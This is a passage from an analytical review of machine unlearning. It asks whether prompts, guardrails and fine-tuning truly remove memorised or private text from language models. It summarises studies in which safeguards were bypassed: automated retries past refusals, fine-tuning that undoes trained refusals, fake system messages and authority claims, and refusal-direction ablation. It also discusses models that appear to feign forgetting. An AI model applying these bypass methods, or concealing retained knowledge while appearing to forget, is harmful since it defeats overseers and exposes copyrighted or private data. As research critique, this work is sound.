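Here h_l is the hidden state after layer l, LN is the normalisation, W_u is the unembedding matrix, and Softmax turns scores into probabilities. The lens gives the output the model would produce if it skipped the layers after l, so at the last layer it gives the model's real output.

The method assumes that the middle layers use the same format as the last one, so it can miss information stored in another format. If the lens does show "Paris" at layer 20, something related to Paris is very probably there.

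### "Paris" inside, "forgot" outside

Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, applied the lens to models that they had trained to forget on command. They fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral-7B to respond to a pair of special markers in the prompt. If the question concerns the word between the markers, the model should answer "forgot", and otherwise it should answer normally. For a marked word u and a question q, training minimised

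- −log P_θ("forgot" | u, q) if q concerned u, and
- −log P_θ(r | u, q) if it didn't, where r is the normal answer.

After training on questions about real authors, Llama-2-7B replied "forgot" to 85% of the new author questions where it should have, and answered 80% of the others correctly. It replied "forgot" to 92.3% of the general-knowledge questions where it should have, but answered only 42.7% of the others.

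In the main example, the prompt marks "Paris" and then asks where one would find the Eiffel Tower. The user's turn ends with a marker that spans several tokens, and the lens already shows "Paris" at a token inside it. At the marker's closing bracket, where the model begins its reply, "forgot" becomes the top prediction only in the last layer. When the prompt marks "Japan" instead, "Paris" appears at the same place and the model gives it as the answer. This second prompt is a useful check because the model might have copied "Paris" from the first.

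Takashiro and colleagues conclude that the models "pretend to forget". The lens can't detect an intention to deceive, so the phrase is best taken as a metaphor. They also describe the correct answer as forming in the middle layers and remaining until the last layer replaces it. The example doesn't quite show this, because "Paris" and "forgot" appear at different tokens, and the model never has to reply at the token where "Paris" appears.

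To measure the effect across many questions, they define an internal answer score, which counts the layers in which the correct answer is the lens's top token:

score = Σₗ δ(answer, argmax logitlens(h_l)),

where δ is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they don't. As written, this gives a whole number for each question, but the reported scores are all below 1. They are probably shares of layers, in which case 0.03 means about one layer in 32. For the models trained in full or with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on to the weights, the scores were 0.02 to 0.06 on author questions and 0.14 to 0.42 on general knowledge. On the kind of question used in training, then, the lens hardly ever put the correct answer first. This is poor support for a story in which the answer survives up to the last layer. The Eiffel Tower question belongs to the general-knowledge group, where the story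 fits better.

However, a low score doesn't show that the answer has gone, because the correct token could rank second in every layer and the score would still be 0. When Takashiro and colleagues trained only the last layer of Llama-2-7B, the score was 0.00, which they interpret as aggressive forgetting. But the other 31 layers kept their original weights, and the model still answered 45% of the author questions correctly when the marked word was irrelevant. Those layers must have been passing on enough information to produce the answers, in a form that the lens did not show as the top-ranked token.

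The study also provides little evidence about system prompts. A plain instruction to forget the marked word scored 0%, but the measure counted only replies of "forgot", which the instruction never mentioned, so a polite refusal would have counted as a failure. The same prompt scored 0% on questions the model was supposed to answer normally, so the scoring was probably too strict about form. When a longer prompt asked for "forgot" and gave five examples, Llama-2-7B gave that reply to 90% of the author questions but answered only 25% of the others correctly. The lens results come from the fine-tuned models, so they can't show what happens when an ordinary model follows an instruction.

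### Ordinary models under a plain instruction

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, used the lens on an unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of 2,500 prompts asked for a one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told the model not to use the obvious word. The most informative prompts are those where, without the instruction, the model would have given that word with a probability of at least 0.8. For these, the lens shows almost no sign of the forbidden word until layer 22 of 28, when its probability starts to rise. When the model follows the instruction, the probability peaks around layer 25 and then falls to an average of 0.22, compared with 0.93 without the instruction. When the model gives the word anyway, the probability keeps rising and ends at 0.86.

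This is much better evidence than the Tokyo study for the claim that a withheld answer can be active. The instruction contains the forbidden word, but the word also rises in the same layers without the instruction, so the model's memory is enough to explain the rise.

Rana also used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see what changes. When the model obeyed, replacing its state after the last layer with the one from the uninstructed run raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38. This is the instruction's whole effect, because no later layers can change the output. Doing the same after layer 25 raised the probability by at most 0.07. The last two layers could therefore do most of the suppressing by themselves, presumably by drawing on the instruction from earlier tokens. These results cover one model and one-word answers, and they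 replace a first version in which Rana found several errors, including one in the lens.

Rana's model had to give a different word, whereas *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied actual refusals. They gave the same Qwen model questions with two options, A and B. One prompt asked for the letter, and the other told the model to withhold it for safety reasons and output only "REFUSE". The model never gave the answer under the second prompt. But a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, recovered the correct letter perfectly on questions not used to train the probe. A weighted sum can't compute the answers, so the refusing model must have computed which option was correct.

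A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model could use it. To test whether it could, Liu, Wang and colleagues copied a single hidden state from the answering run into the refusing run. At the best layers, the model then gave the correct letter every time. This result is not conclusive, because the copied state came from a run that was about to give the answer. The patch may therefore have supplied the letter, just as a long optimised prompt may supply a text.

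Another of their experiments largely avoids this problem. They averaged the difference between refusing and answering states over many questions, which should cancel out anything specific to A or B, and subtracted this average from the refusing state. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and a Gemma 4 model, this could restore correct answers, which must have come from the refusing run. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, it did almost nothing, although the probe-like geometry was just as clear. A withheld answer can therefore be active and usable, but this subtraction doesn't always release it.

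The task is very different from withholding a memorised passage because both options were in the prompt. The model only had to identify the correct one, which is a single bit of information, and didn't have to recall any text.

### Told not to think of aquariums

Other experiments test whether a model represents something it has been told to avoid. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study, Lindsey (2026) had Claude models copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their hidden states aligned with a pattern of activity associated with that word. The alignment was weaker when the models were told not to think about the word, but in most models it was still above the level for random other words. In Claude Opus 4.1 it fell to the random-word level by the final layer, but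 in the older Claude 3 models it didn't.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found the same ordering with probes. For example, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe an Arctic environment and told it to include a white bear, told it not to mention one, or gave neither instruction. The bear was easiest to detect in the hidden states when the model had to include it, harder when the model had to avoid it, and hardest when the prompt didn't bring it up. The avoidance condition still fell in the middle when the prompt forbade only "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", though that description still identifies the bear. No reply written under an instruction to avoid a concept used the forbidden words, but these replies were very slightly closer in meaning to the concept than replies to the neutral prompt.

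Avoidance can leave another kind of trace. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), most models told to hide a secret word steered their writing away from it so conspicuously that a guesser choosing between options did worse than chance. Reversing the guesses recovered much of the information. Guessers who had to name the word without being given options succeeded only 2 times in 210.

In each of these cases, the prompt introduced the concept. Lindsey suggests that the model's attention mechanism may carry some trace of earlier words forward fairly indiscriminately. A model retrained without the Harry Potter books would presumably also represent "Harry Potter" after reading an instruction to forget Harry Potter, so this activity is not evidence that the model remembers the books. The results therefore don't show that instructions can't make a model forget, although they are sometimes taken to.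 They do show that an instruction to forget a concept makes it more active than not mentioning it would.

### How models represent refusal

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a model's hidden states controls refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages. Subtracting this direction, a fixed pattern of numbers, from the hidden states made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later research found many directions that control refusal. It also found a separate signal for whether a request is harmful, which can persist when a jailbreak stops the refusal.

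Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, partly reconcile these findings. Different kinds of refusal have different directions, but steering a model along any of them changes how often it refuses by nearly the same amount. The choice of direction mostly affects how the model words the refusal.

For unlearning, the most interesting distinction is between a model that declines because it never had a passage and can't produce it, and one that declines because it was instructed to. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of closely matched prompts. In each of six models, the shift from answering to refusing pointed in a similar direction for both kinds, with a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean identical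 directions. Differences specific to each kind emerged mainly in the later layers, so someone with access to the weights might be able to tell which kind of refusal occurred even when the replies read the same.

None of these studies tried this on an unlearned model. The late differences may also be shallower than they seem. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) traced one such signal in Qwen3-1.7B and found that it mostly reflected the refusal's opening words, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", and was not a general representation of what the model did or didn't know.

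### When nothing can be read out

Failing to read an answer from a model's hidden states is weak evidence that the answer is absent. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word wasn't in the prompt or the training conversations, so the models couldn't copy it, and they had to use it in some form to give sensible hints. Yet the lens's top guess was right at least once in ten attempts for only 35% of the models. With five guesses per attempt, the figure was 75%. More elaborate tools can fail too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that models trained to describe another model's hidden states can develop blind spots for particular concepts.

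In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) label a model "true erasure" if it rarely names the target and a measure of the target name's probability early in the reply is below 1. This test can catch a model that is close to naming the target, but a firm refusal would also produce a low probability at the start of the reply, so a low reading does not prove erasure.

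During a refusal, the model's hidden states may contain little of a memorised passage. None of these experiments tested passages, only single words, letters and concepts. A model normally computes the fortieth word of a passage only once the first thirty-nine are in its context. When it opens with an apology instead, the first word or the general subject may be active, but most of the passage probably isn't represented in the hidden states, even though the weights could still produce it. The way to test whether they can is to write the beginning of the reply for the model. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) found that this revealed more than the logit lens did in models trained to deny having certain information.

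## Who can recover text that an instruction withholds

Only some people who talk to a model can write the beginning of its reply. An ordinary user of a chat app controls only her own messages. Someone who pays for API access can also automate thousands of requests, change the settings and usually write the system prompt. Someone who has the weights can do all of this and also retrain the model or read its internal states. An instruction not to quote a novel therefore gives very different protection against each of these three people.

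### The ordinary user

Some of the best evidence about ordinary use comes from the lawsuit that the New York Times and other news organisations brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI had to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Rijo (2026) reports in a trade press article, *Explaining regurgitation*, that OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in them, or one in about 830,000 conversations. The news organisations' experts found similarly low rates, and the longest passages were 29 and 43 words long.

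This rate mostly reflects how seldom people ask a chatbot for a newspaper article. It would still amount to about 1,200 cases in every billion conversations. A second test is more informative because it targeted the disputed material. Prompts covering 710 of the works produced more than 68,000 outputs, none containing a copied passage. Neither figure isolates the effect of an instruction, since companies also filter outputs and train their models to refuse. But they suggest that a well-guarded chatbot almost never recites news articles to people who aren't trying to make it.

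Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), published on 1 September for the company's chat apps, bars the model from quoting songs, poems, books or articles, however short the extract. Once the model has declined a request, it must also decline narrower or reworded versions for the rest of the conversation. Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt.

Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks changes to these prompts, found in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that this passage was new in that version. He doubts the timing was a coincidence, because news had broken days earlier that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over lyrics. He also points out that parts of the prompt remain unpublished, so earlier versions may have contained rules that outsiders couldn't see.

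The new rule depends on the model's memory. It covers lines that a user pastes in one at a time and describes as her own song, so the model has to recognise the song to decline. To apply the exemption, it has to know when the work appeared. A model retrained without the song could do neither. The unlearning instruction is therefore most effective for the works that the model remembers best.

### Questions that don't name the thing

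An instruction that identifies something by name can miss a question that describes it without naming it. Anthropic tries to prevent this for drawings by telling the model in its prompt to consider what the drawing would show, even if the user never names the character. In the prompt's example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. The model recognises Sonic, declines to draw him and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead.

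Willison tried this request and got the refusal and the axolotl in nearly the same words as the example. This is weak evidence that the rule works in general, because the prompt contained the answer. A fairer test would use characters that the prompt doesn't describe.

Judging a request by its result is sensible but harder to apply to text than to images. A request for a drawing of a blue hedgehog describes most of the resulting picture, whereas a question about a novel's plot may contain none of the words of the passage that the model then recites. A provider can filter the output by checking it against a stored copy of the book, regardless of how the user phrased the question. An operator who has only a prompt can't do this.

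### The determined API user

Anthropic's published rule doesn't apply to its API customers. *System Prompts*, the company's page of past prompts, states that updates to them do not apply to the Claude API. A developer can therefore pay for access to the model without the instruction, but will still face any refusals the company has trained into the weights and any filters it runs around them. Someone attacking another firm's chatbot also faces that firm's system prompt, as in the famous-quotes experiment on Llama-2, where a search for added tokens got past the instruction.

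Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested how well the remaining safeguards protect books. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States, from four commercial models. They supplied a short opening from each book, and the model had to produce all the text that followed.

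Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is the share of a book's words that the model reproduces in long passages and in the right order:

recall = m / |B|,

where |B| is the number of words in the book and m is the number in matching passages. The program joins matches separated by a few differing words, then discards any passage with fewer than 100 matching words. This makes false positives unlikely, but it also misses shorter copied passages. As a control, the team tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None of the models could continue even its opening.

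For the first Harry Potter book, the results were as follows:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Circumvented safeguards to start? | Cost of main run | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 | 821 words |

Gemini and Grok continued the book when asked directly, although Gemini's recitation filter interrupted some early runs until the researchers changed their settings and requests. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first and produced text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Claude then reproduced nearly all of four books, two of them under copyright.

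Harry Potter was far from typical. Most of the experiments recovered 10% or less of a book. The team had mainly chosen books that another model was known to have memorised heavily, so an average novel would presumably yield less. But even a low percentage of a long book can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok was about 3,700 words.

The table also shouldn't be used to rank the models. Each figure comes from a single run, with settings the researchers chose separately for each model to recover as much text as they could. GPT-4.1's 4.0% reflects a refusal at the end of the first chapter, not necessarily a lack of memory. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more when they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals. They also noticed that GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later fulfilled an identical one.

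Providers have since replaced all four models, so the figures don't measure how much a user could extract today. They also don't measure in-context unlearning directly, because the safeguards were trained refusals and system-level guardrails rather than a system prompt alone. With only an instruction in place, the same effort would probably recover more text.

News articles seem much harder to extract than famous novels. In the New York Times case, according to Rijo, the publishers' experts sent more than 250 million adversarial prompts to non-public models and configurations available only through the API. They obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the disputed works, and on average less than 4.4% of each. This is more than ordinary users got, but very little for so many prompts. One likely reason is that many copies of a bestseller circulate online, while a routine news report may appear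 only a few times in the training data.

### Customers who can retrain the model

Some providers also let API customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can undo trained refusals that a prompt would have to get around. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. After fine-tuning only on novels by Haruki Murakami, the models reproduced passages, some over 460 words long, from books by more than 30 other authors.

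The paper's headline claim is that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. This figure uses the measure that Cooper criticised, which counts any run of five matching words and pools the runs from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, so a capable model could have rebuilt some short phrases from the wording of the summaries. The same procedure gave 19.4% for *The Handmaid's Tale* when GPT-4o had been fine-tuned on machine-written stories, which the paper treats as almost no extraction.

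A breakdown by Liu and colleagues supports much of this criticism. When they fine-tuned models on one author's work and tested them on other authors' work, 76.6% of the matched words were in runs of only five to nine words. But the breakdown also shows that some of the extraction was real. For GPT-4o, runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of *Coraline*, which neither chance nor a summary can plausibly explain. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine.

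These experiments also reveal a problem for any instruction that depends on identifying the passage from the question alone, because the fine-tuned models often recited a different part of the book from the one the prompt described. This was true of 39.9% of GPT-4o's verbatim runs longer than 20 words. One excerpt from *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different prompts. It isn't clear that unmodified models behave this way, since they rarely produced long passages.

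### The person who holds the weights

An instruction gives no protection against someone who has the weights, because she can run the model without it. The same is true of every guardrail that works as a separate program, including detectors like DRAGON's. Without relying on the model to comply with a request, she can also write the first half of a passage as though the model had already produced it, or feed in the whole text and read off the probability of each word. A refusal can't affect these probabilities, because the model doesn't generate a reply when they are calculated.

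How much text someone can recover depends on what the model has memorised. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured how much of 200 books a range of models with downloadable weights had memorised. The amount varied enormously by model and book, but in extreme cases they could generate a whole book almost word for word. For example, they recovered the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B after supplying only a short opening. These were base models, which developers haven't trained to behave as chatbots, so there were no refusals to overcome.

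Trained refusals are harder to bypass than an instruction in the prompt, because deleting text from the input doesn't remove them. Meta released versions of Llama 3.1 405B from before and after chat training, so the two can be compared directly. Liu and colleagues found that the base version could produce passages of up to 2,680 words and scored 92.0 on their five-word measure. Chat training lowered the scores for the tested books to between 10.5 and 24.5, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised them again to between 49.7 and 80.3. The measure exaggerates the amount of memorisation, but the fall and recovery are large enough to suggest that chat training had mostly hidden the text. Anyone who downloads such a model can repeat the fine-tuning or simply use the base version.

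Far fewer people have access to the weights of a closed model than to those of an open one: some of the company's staff, a thief, or an expert to whom a court gives access. An employee who can copy the weights may also be able to open the training data, in which case she would learn little from the weights that she couldn't look up. People who download an open model usually don't have the original data, and the weights may be their only way to get a private record. It therefore makes little sense to publish a model's weights and rely on a recommended system prompt to protect anyone in the training data.

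The "illusion of compliance" that Schwarzschild and colleagues worry about deceives an inspector who has only the chat window. It fails if she can demand the model without its prompt, so the rules on what inspectors may ask for matter at least as much as the test they run.

### When hiding something gives it away

A system prompt can reveal what it is meant to hide. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compares these prompts to warning signs and reads them as lists of things that the model "used to do before it was told not to do". A rule against discussing a named person's bankruptcy gives away nearly all of the information it is meant to withhold, whereas a rule against quoting song lyrics gives away very little, because people already know that models train on lyrics.

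Keeping the prompt secret helps only a little, because users can ask the chatbot about it. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool that the published prompt doesn't mention. The reply included the rules for using the tool and a statement that they came from a part of the prompt that Anthropic doesn't publish.

Refusals can show what an instruction covers even if nobody sees the instruction. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to refuse questions about certain people or companies. Using only the models' replies, they identified the hidden names every time and reconstructed up to 95% of the questions that the models had learned to refuse. In their example, a medical assistant has unlearned a link between a patient and HIV treatment, and its unusual refusal to the right question discloses the link without confirming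 it.

The attackers in this study were helped by having a pool of candidate names and a set of similar questions that the model still answered. The benchmarks were also small and artificial, and the training had changed the models' weights, so this was not in-context unlearning. But the attack needs only a visible difference between refusals and ordinary answers, and an instruction can create the same difference.

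A simple calculation suggests how large the leak could be. ICCU, the guardrail that keeps only refusal rules, refused 92.5% of questions about 20 forgotten authors on TOFU and 0.6% of the others. TOFU has 200 authors, so one chosen at random has a 10% chance of being on the list. Suppose that the 0.6% also holds for the remaining authors. After a single refused question about an author, the chance becomes

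(0.1 × 0.925) / (0.1 × 0.925 + 0.9 × 0.006) ≈ 94%.

The cruder filter in the same comparison refused 50.7% of questions about people on the list and 14.8% of questions about others, so a refusal raises the chance that someone is on the list only to about 28%. A refusal from the better guardrail is stronger evidence that someone is on the list, because that guardrail rarely refuses questions about anyone else.

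An operator can reduce this leak in two ways. It can refuse a whole category, as Anthropic does with lyrics, so that a refusal doesn't indicate whether the model has memorised a particular song. This makes the chatbot less useful, and "all private individuals" is much harder to define than "all song lyrics". Alternatively, the operator can give invented answers instead of refusals, as DRAGON does, which hides the list better but misleads users.

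### Does it matter if extraction is expensive?

Defenders of guardrails can accept nearly all of this and reply that no safeguard is perfect. They want recovery to take more effort than the text is worth, and they can add several layers to achieve this. If an attempt takes effort c and succeeds with probability q, the expected effort for one success is c/q. Two layers that each let through one attempt in ten would together let through one in a hundred if they failed independently. In practice they may not, because a determined user will keep using any request that gets past both.

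Each layer also has costs for honest users. Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *CopyShield*, made Llama-3.1-8B memorise five old novels and then compared three defences, one at a time. Without any defence, near-verbatim recall averaged 0.263 on the test passages. The results were:

- Adjusting the probability of each word as the model wrote lowered recall only to about 0.2, but almost never spoiled an answer.
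- A detector that read the model's hidden states and triggered a refusal lowered recall to 0.029. In calibration, it also wrongly flagged 11.3% of harmless factual questions.
- Training the model to prefer refusals lowered recall to 0.002, but 58% of its answers to factual questions became repetitive or broken. On a second model, this happened with only 10–14% of answers.

The study tested these defences separately, and none of them was a system prompt. It also used ordinary requests, so it provides little evidence of how much each defence would slow a determined attacker.

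Extra attempts aren't always a serious obstacle. For the Harry Potter book, Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 attempts to get past Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first refusal and 5,179 to get past GPT-4.1's, but a program sends the requests, and the researchers describe this stage as cheap. The main expense was generating the book, which cost about $120 with Claude. Gemini's copy cost $2.44, although about a quarter of the book was missing and the researchers had spent time finding settings that worked.

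The cost of extraction is a good defence when the withheld text is already for sale. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o part of the fine-tuning study cost at least $11,500, or about $140 for each of the 81 books, and asks why anyone would pay that much for scattered fragments. A publisher who fears losing sales could reasonably accept a guardrail that makes copying this inconvenient. The difficulty may also matter in court, because Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to ask whether extraction is straightforward.

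Someone who wants private information can't buy a cheaper copy in a shop instead of extracting it from a model. Rijo mentions a study, cited in a draft report for the Council of Europe, in which extracting email signatures from a model cost around $200. Few people would pay that for a phone number that a stranger had asked to have deleted, but a stalker might.

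## Whether methods that change the weights remove more

An operator who worries about that stalker may want to change the model itself as well as its prompt. Fine-tuning has one clear advantage over a prompt, since nobody can undo it by deleting a line of text. But most of the evidence suggests that the common methods only make the model unlikely to give an answer it could still produce, although people often assume that fine-tuning removes content that a prompt would only suppress.

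### Early signs that the text was still there

In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran their compression test, which looks for prompts shorter than the text they elicit, on fine-tuned models as well as a prompted one. They trained Phi-1.5, a small open model, on all of TOFU's invented authors, then used gradient ascent to make it forget 5% of the material. After 16 steps, the model could not exactly complete any of the answers it was meant to forget, but a considerable share were still compressible. After 20 steps, it gave false professions for one author's parents.

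TOFU's answers tend to repeat the question's wording and follow stock patterns, which the model could also have learned from the 190 authors it was meant to remember. The experiment did not run the same search on a copy trained without the forgotten authors, which would have shown how much of the compression came from these patterns.

They also examined the version of Llama-2 that Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. It still answered questions about the books correctly when asked in Russian, and tended to find right answers more probable than wrong ones. Prompts designed to force an affirmative reply elicited 57% of the answers from the original model and 50% after unlearning, though they contained no information about the answers. A model that had never trained on the novels would also know some of this from reviews and fan sites, so 50% overstates how much the model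 retained from the novels themselves. But the drop was small, so the fine-tuning had changed little.

### Prompts and fine-tuning on the same benchmark

Gupta and colleagues later made a more direct comparison. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU and applied six methods to the same copy. Two of these leave the weights alone. One is in-context unlearning with a wrong answer in the prompt, and the other, SPUL, adds a short sequence of trained input vectors. The other four change the weights:

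- NPO makes the forgotten answers less probable than they are in a frozen copy of the model.
- SimNPO is a simpler version that needs no frozen copy.
- AltPO also rewards plausible false answers.
- RMU pushes the model's internal representations of the forgotten material in a random direction.

Their main score, Forget Quality, is the p-value of TOFU's comparison with a reference model that never trained on the forgotten authors. Let F(t) be the share of questions on which a model's truth ratio (how probable it finds wrong answers relative to the right one) is at most t. The test finds the largest gap between the two models,

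D = max over t of |F_unlearned(t) − F_reference(t)|,

and computes how often a gap at least this large would arise by chance if the models didn't differ. A high score means that the test found no clear difference.

| Method | Forget Quality, 2 authors (1%) | 10 authors (5%) | 20 authors (10%) | Answers recovered by adversarial questions (2 authors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context unlearning | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | not tested |
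| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | not tested |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| Original model | – | – | – | 87.5% |

The scores for in-context unlearning fall sharply as the forget set grows, but they are p-values, which depend on the number of questions as well as on the gap between the prompted model and the reference. The three forget sets have 40, 200 and 400 questions. If each score comes from one test on all the questions, the scores correspond to gaps of about 0.20, 0.13 and 0.12. In that case, the scores fall because the test detects a difference more easily with more questions, not because the prompted model moved further from the reference.

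By TOFU's measure, three of the four fine-tuned models still behaved much more like a model never trained on the forgotten authors than the prompted model did. NPO's score of 0.942 on 400 questions corresponds to a gap of only about 0.04.

### Asking the same questions more insistently

Despite their high scores, the fine-tuned models had not stopped giving the answers. Gupta and colleagues asked each of the 40 questions about two authors the models were meant to forget in eight ways, including role play, a claim of authority and a fake system message. A second model wrote the prompts and reworded those that failed. A third model scored how much of the true answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a success.

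These questions recovered answers in 72.8% to 84.3% of cases, compared with 87.5% for the original model. Fake system messages and claims of authority worked best, at 82.5% to 90%, while multiple-choice versions worked in 45% to 70% of cases. Even simply asking the model to answer from its training data and give the full facts worked about 80% of the time.

However, the judge was not very reliable. One researcher checked ten replies without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with it on seven. The judge missed one real disclosure and counted two false answers as leaks, including a reply that gave an author's parents the wrong professions. Ten hand-picked replies are too few to estimate an error rate, but they cast particular doubt on the figure for RMU, the highest. Of the three RMU replies checked, two wrongly described a novelist as a writer on computer programming, and the third contained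 little that a reader couldn't have guessed from the question.

Gupta and colleagues also didn't run the adversarial test on the reference model, so it isn't clear how many answers a model could have guessed. In their main example, SimNPO's model gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which it could have guessed from his name. But guessing can't explain every answer. NPO's model repeated word for word a long sentence about how one author's parents had influenced his style, and AltPO's model correctly gave the Prix Goncourt as another author's award. These models had clearly kept some of the material they were meant to forget, but the share they kept could be well below 73%.

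The adversarial test excluded the two prompt-based methods because their Forget Quality was near zero on the larger forget sets. That is a weak reason, since the test used only the smallest set, on which in-context unlearning wasn't distinguishable from the reference. A prompted model would probably have done no better, because several of the attacks are designed to override instructions. But the study doesn't show whether prompting or fine-tuning resists insistent questions better.

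Translated questions seemed to recover far less. Across seven languages, only 2.95% of replies counted as leaks, which seems to conflict with the Harry Potter model's answers in Russian. The scoring may explain this, because it measured how closely a reply's wording matched the reference answer. If the reference stayed in English, a reply in Arabic could reveal everything and still score close to zero. The rates for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese were zero for all four models, while German had the highest rate, at 10%.

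### Forgotten text that returns when the weights are rounded

Better evidence comes from a routine step that adds no information about the text. To run a model on cheaper hardware, people often quantise it, which means rounding each weight to one of a few permitted values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write this as

Q(w) = Δ · Round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

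where w is a weight, N is the number of bits per weight and Δ is the distance between permitted values. Suppose that the largest weight in a group is 0.8 and that unlearning has moved another weight from 0.21 to 0.23. With 4 bits, Δ is 0.1 and both values round to 0.2, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625 and the two values stay distinct.

"Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization" tests gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO) on the MUSE benchmark's news articles and Harry Potter books. After unlearning with methods that include an extra term to protect its other abilities, the model kept an average of 21% of the knowledge it was meant to forget. After 4-bit quantisation, it kept 83%. Quantisation only rounds the weights and can't add the texts, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights after unlearning. This could happen without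 an attacker. A company could unlearn a book, compress the model to save money and find that its chatbot recites the book again.

Zhang and colleagues explain that unlearning changes the weights very little. Developers want to preserve the model's other abilities, so they use learning rates of about 0.00001 or lower, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 8B with a peak rate of 0.0003. *QUAIL* (2026) gives a formal version, in which quantisation cancels unlearning if most weights move by less than Δ/2, where Δ is the gap between adjacent quantised values. That condition is too loose, because a weight that moves by d crosses a rounding boundary with a probability of roughly d/Δ, so moves just under Δ/2 would change nearly half the rounded weights. The explanation does work for much smaller moves.

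Larger changes survive rounding better but do more damage. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, measured the damage when models had to forget real public figures. Their retain cost is

C = (accuracy lost on other topics) / (accuracy lost on the forgotten people).

For each percentage point of accuracy that Llama-3-8B lost on the forgotten people, it lost 0.28 points on other topics with gradient ascent, 0.33 with NPO and 0.61 with AltPO. AltPO caused the most forgetting, lowering accuracy on the forgotten people from 92.3% to 28.1%, but accuracy on other topics fell from 92.1% to 52.8%. Ye and colleagues also found that training on false answers made models invent more facts about unrelated subjects. On TOFU, AltPO's overall usefulness was about the same as NPO's, so a benchmark of invented authors may miss much of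 the damage that forgetting real people does to a model's other knowledge.

*KUDA* (2026) presents a method whose effect largely survived 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation on MUSE and WMDP, so quantisation doesn't always reverse unlearning. But surviving quantisation doesn't prove removal, because a quantised model can presumably still follow an instruction not to quote a novel that remains in its weights.

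### Forgotten text that returns after brief training

Another common test is relearning, which involves fine-tuning the unlearned model briefly and checking whether the forgotten material comes back. The result depends heavily on the training data. *BLADE* (2026) reports that even its own strong method performed worse after one pass over the forgotten TOFU questions and answers. But a model that never had those answers would also learn them from this training, so relearning suggests that the material remained only if the unlearned model learns it faster than the retrained reference.

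*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison with Llama-2 on TOFU. Models that had unlearned through gradient ascent, NPO or training to say "I don't know" recovered the answers quickly. The paper's own method delayed recovery for longer but still fell short of the retrained model.

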